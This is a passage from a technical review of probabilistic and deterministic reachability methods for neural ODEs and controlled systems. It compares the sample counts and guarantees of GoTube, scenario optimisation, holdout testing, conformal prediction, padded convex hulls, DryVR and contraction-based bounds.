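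If the floor absorbs the impact, two balls dropped from different heights come to rest in the same state, so the flow is no longer one-to-one. The farthest trajectory could then start in the interior of the ball of initial states, where GoTube does not sample. The assumptions are more plausible for the pendulum tasks, which normally involve no such impacts.

These problems matter less for switching control than for verification. If the tube is too small, the expert just takes over more often than necessary. That could happen here, because the paper gives μ as 1.1 in the text but 1.0 in the appendix, and with μ = 1 the radius is only the sample maximum. A tube that is too wide is more dangerous, since it can include states that the expert would never visit and may not be able to recover from.

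The paper also proposes to guarantee the trained novice's safety by computing a second tube around the novice's trajectories and checking that it lies inside the expert's tube. This is sound if the expert's tube avoids all unsafe states and the novice's tube is correct with a known probability at all time stamps together. But this is verification again, so a tube that is too small becomes dangerous. With γ = 0.2 at each time stamp, the error probabilities add up to 1 after five time stamps.

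## Other guarantees that sampled trajectories can support

GoTube aims to bound the farthest of all trajectories that start in the initial ball, which can take far too many random samples in 12 dimensions. Users who can accept a small share of starting states leading outside the tube need only a few hundred trajectories for a sound guarantee. Covering every starting state requires knowing more about the system, such as a guaranteed Lipschitz constant.

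### Covering 99 percent of starting states

Suppose we draw N starting states independently from a distribution over the initial ball, simulate them, and report the sample maximum m̄ as the radius, without a tightness factor. We want mass coverage, meaning that at most a share ε of starting states travel farther than m̄.

Let q be the distance that a share ε of starting states exceed. The claim is false only if m̄ is below q, and that happens only if all N samples come from the other 1 − ε. The probability of this is (1 − ε)^N. To keep it at or below γ, we need

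N ≥ ln γ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = γ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 458.2, so 459 random trajectories give 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of starting states travel farther than the sample maximum.

The formula looks like SLR's N_max with ε in place of p. But p shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, while the user chooses ε, so the 459 samples are enough in any dimension. We don't need a Lipschitz constant or a continuous flow either, so the result also holds for walking robots whose feet hit the ground.

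However, the uncovered 1 percent can contain the starting states that matter most. In the flow with two destinations, more than 99 percent of runs with 459 samples from the sphere miss the tiny part that leads to −1, and nearly all of these give a radius far too small. If the unsafe states surround −1, the tube passes the safety check even though some trajectories are unsafe, and the mass-coverage claim is still true.

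Even without a second destination, the radius can be well below the true maximum. In the 12-dimensional linear example, 459 samples typically give a radius of about 0.13, while the true maximum is 0.165.

The 1 percent also applies to the distribution that the user sampled from. GoTube draws its samples from the surface of the ball, so a claim about the whole ball would need new samples from the whole ball. If the real starting states follow a different distribution whose density is never more than five times the sampling density, up to 5 percent of them can be outside.

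For small ε, N is roughly ln(1/γ)/ε, so ruling out rare failures takes many trajectories. Showing with 99 percent confidence that at most one starting state in a million fails takes 4.6 million.

### Fitting a better shape with scenario optimisation

A ball around the central trajectory often fits the reachable set badly. Devonport and Arcak (2020) instead used scenario optimisation to estimate reachable sets with boxes and ellipsoids. Their method simulates trajectories from N random starting states and finds the smallest box or ellipsoid that contains all the final states.

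A more flexible shape can fit the samples too closely, so it needs more of them. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, give the condition for a convex optimisation problem. If the set has p adjustable numbers and contains every sample, it misses at most a share ε of random trajectories with confidence 1 − γ, provided that

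Σ (from i = 0 to p − 1) C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ γ.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. The sum is the probability that fewer than p of N random draws land in a region with probability ε. With p = 1, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, so the 459-sample result is the simplest case.

Solving the condition for ε = γ = 0.01 gives these approximate sample counts:

| Type of set | Adjustable numbers in n dimensions | Trajectories, n = 2 | Trajectories, n = 12 |
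|---|---|---|---|
| Ball with a fixed centre | 1 | 459 | 459 |
| Box | 2n | 1,000 | 3,700 |
| Ellipsoid | n(n + 3)/2 | 1,160 | 11,300 |

*Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (2021) uses the formula N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/γ) + p), which is easier to calculate but requires more samples, about 18,900 for the 12-dimensional ellipsoid.

The same condition can cover a whole tube. A tube with 50 separately chosen radii has 50 adjustable numbers, so it needs about 6,800 trajectories. The guarantee applies to all 50 time stamps together, so at most 1 percent of starting states leave the tube at one or more of them. If the user fixes the relative sizes of the radii beforehand and adjusts only a common scale, 459 trajectories are again enough.

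The condition does not apply to non-convex problems, such as fitting a curved set made of several overlapping bumps. A variant called wait-and-judge handles these by solving the problem first and then counting the samples whose removal would change the solution. To count them, it solves the problem again for each removed sample, which can take hours.

### Testing a finished tube

Holdout testing avoids this work by evaluating the set on trajectories that were not used to build it. The user builds a set by any method, draws M new starting states, and counts how many of the new trajectories leave the set. If k of them leave, the upper limit on the true share of trajectories that leave is the largest ε for which seeing k or fewer would still have probability at least γ. If none leave, this limit is at most ln(1/γ)/M.

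Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, compared the two approaches on sets built from overlapping bumps, with γ = 10⁻⁹. Each method had 3,000 samples in total. The first system was the Duffing oscillator, a forced nonlinear oscillator that can behave chaotically, and the second was a quadrotor model with six state variables. For holdout testing, the table shows the split between construction and testing that gave the lowest limit:

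| System | Method | Limit on the share outside | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | Holdout, 1,500 to build and 1,500 to test | 1.8% | 10–15 seconds |
| Duffing oscillator | Wait-and-judge | 3.5% | 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor | Holdout, 1,000 to build and 2,000 to test | 1.9% | 35–50 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Wait-and-judge | 5.1% | 5.5 hours |

Choosing the best split after seeing the results makes the holdout method look slightly better than it is, but this hardly matters with such a small γ. An uneven split is a bigger risk. With only 10 test samples, the limit on the Duffing oscillator was 87 percent.

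Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues also tested a tube for a two-dimensional linear system, counting a trajectory as a violation if it left the tube at any time stamp. Of 1,500 test trajectories, 138 did, which gave an upper limit of 14.4 percent on the probability of a violation and showed that the tube was poor.

A GoTube user can test the finished tube by sampling 459 new trajectories from the initial ball. If they all stay inside the tube, the user has 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of starting states lead outside it. This guarantee covers all time stamps at once and does not depend on GoTube's caps or stopping rule. The test can also check each trajectory at many times between the time stamps.

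The user has to fix the number of trajectories in advance. A test that allows one violation needs 662 trajectories, and one that allows two needs 838. A user who sees one violation among 459 trajectories cannot simply continue to 662, because the second chance to pass raises the error probability.

### Predicting the next trajectory

Conformal prediction adjusts the size of a set whose shape is fixed. A score measures how far out each trajectory is, for example the largest value over the time stamps of its distance from the centre divided by the planned radius. The user scores K new trajectories and resizes the set to match a high quantile of these scores.

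With 99 trajectories, the set can extend to the largest score. The next trajectory is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 1 percent probability of falling outside the set. This gives 99 percent coverage with fewer than a quarter of the 459 samples.

But this 99 percent is an average over all the sets the procedure might produce. The probability that a particular set leaves out more than 1 percent of trajectories is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37 percent. A user who will rely on one tube for thousands of runs should therefore use a stronger guarantee, training-conditional coverage, which limits the share of trajectories outside that particular tube with a stated confidence. If the set still extends to the largest score, limiting this share to 1 percent with 99 percent confidence takes 459 sampled trajectories.

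When only the size of the set is adjustable, scenario optimisation, holdout testing and conformal prediction all use the same binomial probabilities. In conformal prediction, the user chooses how many calibration trajectories to leave outside the set, and this determines its size, whereas in holdout testing the user fixes the set first and then counts the trajectories that fall outside it.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak measured what happens when a user of conformal prediction chooses that number after looking at the data and so has to divide the error probability among all the possible numbers. For an ellipsoid around the Duffing oscillator's final states, 1,500 samples gave a limit of 2.80 percent, compared with 2.26 percent for holdout testing. With 15,000 samples, the limits were 0.84 and 0.73 percent.

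They also prove that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation give identical sets for a particular choice of sample size and ε. That choice is unusable at small error probabilities. At γ = 0.01, for example, their formula requires keeping more samples than the user drew. Comparing the binomial probabilities directly avoids this problem.

In an experiment with 1,047 samples, conformal prediction reduced the ellipsoid's volume by 3.2, from about 19.5, while scenario optimisation reduced it by only 0.2. However, the smaller conformal set had a weaker guarantee, because the conformal settings allowed coverage as low as 90 percent and the scenario settings required at least 95 percent. With 72,347 samples, the sets were nearly identical.

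Conformal prediction can also account for a learned model's errors. Hashemi, Qin, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2023) computed reachable sets for a neural network that approximates the system, then enlarged them by a quantile of the network's prediction errors. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh's *PCA-DDReach* (2025) uses principal component analysis to make this enlargement less conservative. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) propagates the initial set through a least-squares model using zonotopes, which are polytopes built by adding line segments, and applies training-conditional conformal prediction to the model's errors.

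These methods can handle random noise, because a noisy trajectory still has a score. This makes them an option for neural stochastic differential equations, which GoTube cannot verify. Their guarantees usually assume that future trajectories follow the same distribution as the calibration data. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) relaxes this assumption with a robust form of conformal prediction.

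### Why padding a 99 percent set is not enough

Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues show that in high dimensions, enlarging the set a little is not enough to turn mass coverage into full coverage. Suppose the missed starting states form a small ball inside an n-dimensional initial ball of radius 1. If they make up a share ε of the volume, the small ball has radius ε^(1/n). With a Lipschitz constant L, a trajectory from its centre can end as far as L·ε^(1/n) outside the set.

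If the missed ball holds 1 percent of the initial ball's volume (ε = 0.01), its radius is 0.1 times the initial ball's in two dimensions but 0.68 times in 12. Reducing the ratio to 0.1 in 12 dimensions requires ε = 10⁻¹², which takes trillions of samples.

Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues conclude that converting a probabilistic guarantee into a deterministic one is rarely worthwhile. They point out that a user who has a Lipschitz constant can instead get a deterministic guarantee from evenly spaced starting states, with about as many samples. This is a good argument against enlarging a 99 percent set, but it does not make it acceptable to cover only most of the probability mass when a rare failure would be catastrophic.

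### Padded convex hulls

*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* analyses a method by Lew, Janson, Bonalli and Pavone that covers every reachable state with high probability. The algorithm simulates trajectories from random starting states, takes the convex hull of the final states (the smallest convex set containing them), and pads it by a distance *a* in every direction.

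The proof covers the surface of the initial set with D small balls of radius a/(2L), where L is a Lipschitz constant of the flow. Let Λ be the smallest probability that a sample lands within a/(2L) of a given surface point. The chance that at least one of the D balls contains no sample is at most

D · (1 − Λ)^M

for M samples. If every ball contains a sample, each surface point is within a/L of one, and the flow stretches this distance to at most a. The padded hull then contains the whole reachable set, because the boundary of the reachable set comes from the surface.

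In the two-dimensional linear example, setting a = 0.0165, a tenth of the true maximum, gives a/(2L) = 0.005, D = 63 and, for samples on the circle, Λ = 1.6 percent. With these values, 445 samples give 95 percent confidence. This is more than SLR's bound of 93 because a hull requires samples all around the circle, while a radius requires only one near a maximiser. The hull follows the ellipse of reachable states much more closely than a disc can, but in 12 dimensions the same calculation gives more than 10¹⁶ samples.

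Lew and his co-authors tested the method on a two-dimensional system with a small neural controller. With a padding of 0.02 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, 1,400 samples were enough for a confidence of 99.99 percent. The hulls were also more accurate than balls computed by the same algorithm. They called the ball version "GoTube", but the comparison tests the shape of the set, not GoTube's caps or stopping rule.

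If the sensitivity matrix changes slowly, fewer samples can be enough. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, prove that the error of the unpadded hull is at most

½ · (L/δ0 + H) · s²

for an initial ball of radius δ0. Here s is a distance within which every surface point has a sample, and H is a Lipschitz constant of the sensitivity matrix. The simpler bound is L·s. For an error of 0.0165 in the linear example, where H is 0, the new bound requires only 7 evenly spaced samples and the simpler one requires 32. The number still grows exponentially with the dimension, but with about half the exponent.

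GoTube's theory also excludes disturbances that push the state throughout its motion. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023) handles bounded disturbances by integrating an extra vector alongside each state. This vector determines the worst disturbance at every moment, so the method samples the vector's starting direction from a sphere instead of sampling entire disturbance signals. The method requires smooth dynamics and smooth, strictly convex disturbance sets, and in its basic form the disturbances must be able to push the state in every direction.

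### How contraction changes the sample count

The Lipschitz constant of f can greatly exaggerate how quickly trajectories separate. A better measure is the growth rate c, a number for which

(x − y) · (f(x) − f(y)) ≤ c‖x − y‖²

for all states x and y. The left-hand side is half the rate of change of the squared distance between two trajectories. Their distance therefore grows by at most a factor of e^(ct). If c is negative, all trajectories converge, and the system is called contracting.

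In *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) use this rate, c, to calculate how many random final states are enough to locate the reachable set to within a distance a. The number grows roughly as (e^(cT)·R/a)ⁿ, where n is the dimension, R is the radius of the initial ball and T is the horizon. Constants that also depend on n make it larger. In 12 dimensions, a flow that contracts distances by a factor of e needs about 160,000 times fewer samples than one that preserves them.

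In a test on a two-dimensional spiral with c = −1 and a Lipschitz constant of about 4, the number of samples needed for an accuracy of 0.03 fell from about 30,000 at time 0 to about 100 at time 2.75. A bound based on the Lipschitz constant would have predicted a steep increase.

On simulated robot arms, halving the error took about 8 times as many random samples with four state variables and about 25 times as many with eight. Choosing starting states adaptively helped, but halving the error with eight variables still took about 19 times as many samples.

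Liu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method with access only to random final states can avoid the exponential growth. This extends the earlier result in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* to initial sets with sharp corners and to contracting systems. The proof does not apply to methods with access to both the initial set and the equations, so it does not rule out a better algorithm for neural ODEs.

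### Learning the growth rate from simulations

DryVR, a tool for verifying automotive systems, is designed for users who have a simulator but no usable equations. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, use simulations to learn a discrepancy function, which bounds the distance between two trajectories given their initial distance and the elapsed time. In its exponential form, the bound is

distance at time t ≤ K · e^(ct) · initial distance.

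Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line. Each pair of simulated trajectories gives a point at each time, with t on one axis and the logarithm of the stretching on the other. DryVR searches for a line that lies above these points. It then simulates a few trajectories and surrounds each with a tube whose width it computes from the line.

Fan and colleagues found that 15 to 20 simulations usually gave a function that held for nearly all other simulations. DryVR verified their automotive benchmarks, or found a counterexample, within a few minutes. The benchmarks included emergency braking, lane merging and powertrain control. DryVR can also combine results for separate driving modes into a result for long sequences of modes.

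The safety guarantee holds only if the learned line is correct for every relevant pair of trajectories, but learning theory shows only that it is probably correct for most random pairs. The same gap exists for GoTube's Δλ.

We can use the scenario condition to estimate how many pairs we need for even the weaker claim. A line has two adjustable numbers, so we need 662 independent pairs, or 1,324 trajectories, to be 99 percent confident that at most 1 percent of random pairs violate it. Twenty trajectories give only ten pairs that share no trajectory. In the flow with two destinations, 20 random trajectories would almost certainly all go to +1, so the line would show rapid convergence.

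This may be acceptable for a smooth vehicle model that engineers understand well, but it is much riskier for a neural controller that can switch abruptly between two actions.

### Proving more from a single simulation

If the equations are available, we can calculate a guaranteed growth rate instead of learning one. In the Euclidean metric, c can be the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 over a convex region that contains the trajectories, where J is the Jacobian of f. One simulation of the central trajectory then gives a tube of radius

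δ0 · e^(ct)

that contains every trajectory from the initial ball. It also covers the times between time stamps. A validated solver for the centre makes the tube fully deterministic.

In the linear example, c is 0.5 and the radius at time 1 is 0.1649, which equals the true maximum. For the rotation x′ = y, y′ = −x, c is 0, so a ball keeps its size, whereas upright boxes grew sixteenfold in one revolution.

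Some neural ODEs, such as x′ = −x + W·tanh(x) with weight matrix W, have an equally simple bound. The slope of tanh is between 0 and 1, so c = ‖W‖ − 1 is always valid. If ‖W‖ is 0.8, the tube shrinks to 14 percent of its initial radius after 10 seconds, however many neurons there are. But if ‖W‖ is 3, the bound allows the radius to grow by a factor of nearly 500 million in that time, even though the real trajectories may still converge.

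More careful methods calculate c only near the simulated trajectory and choose a better metric. *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024) bounds the growth rate with an interval matrix that is never wider than the usual interval Jacobian. *Geometric Reachability for Attitude Control Systems via Contraction Theory* (2025) uses finitely many simulations and an optimised metric to enclose the possible orientations and angular velocities of a rotating body. For systems with random noise, *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) combines a contraction-based enclosure of the noise-free system with a probabilistic bound on the effect of the noise.

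A user with a neural ODE should probably try a growth-rate bound before any sampling method. The bound takes little computation, and if the resulting tube avoids the unsafe states, it establishes safety without any error probability.

### Matching the question to a method

The sample counts below are for a 1 percent limit and 99 percent confidence, unless the table gives other values.

| Question | Method | What the user has to know | Trajectories |
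|---|---|---|---|
| Do at least 99 percent of starting states stay inside this finished tube? | Holdout test | The distribution of starting states | 459, if none leaves the tube |
| What is the smallest ellipsoid that holds at least 99 percent of final states? | Scenario optimisation | The distribution of starting states | About 1,160 in 2 dimensions and 11,300 in 12 |
| Will the next trajectory stay inside, with 99 percent probability on average? | Conformal prediction | That the next trajectory follows the same distribution as the samples | 99 |
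| Does the set contain every reachable state, in a low-dimensional system? | Padded convex hull | A guaranteed Lipschitz constant of the flow | 445 in the 2-dimensional linear example, at 95 percent confidence |
| Is a system safe if only a simulator is available? | DryVR | That the learned discrepancy function is correct | 15–20 in typical automotive examples |
| Does the tube contain every trajectory, with no error probability? | Growth-rate bound | The equations, and a growth rate small enough to be useful | 1 |
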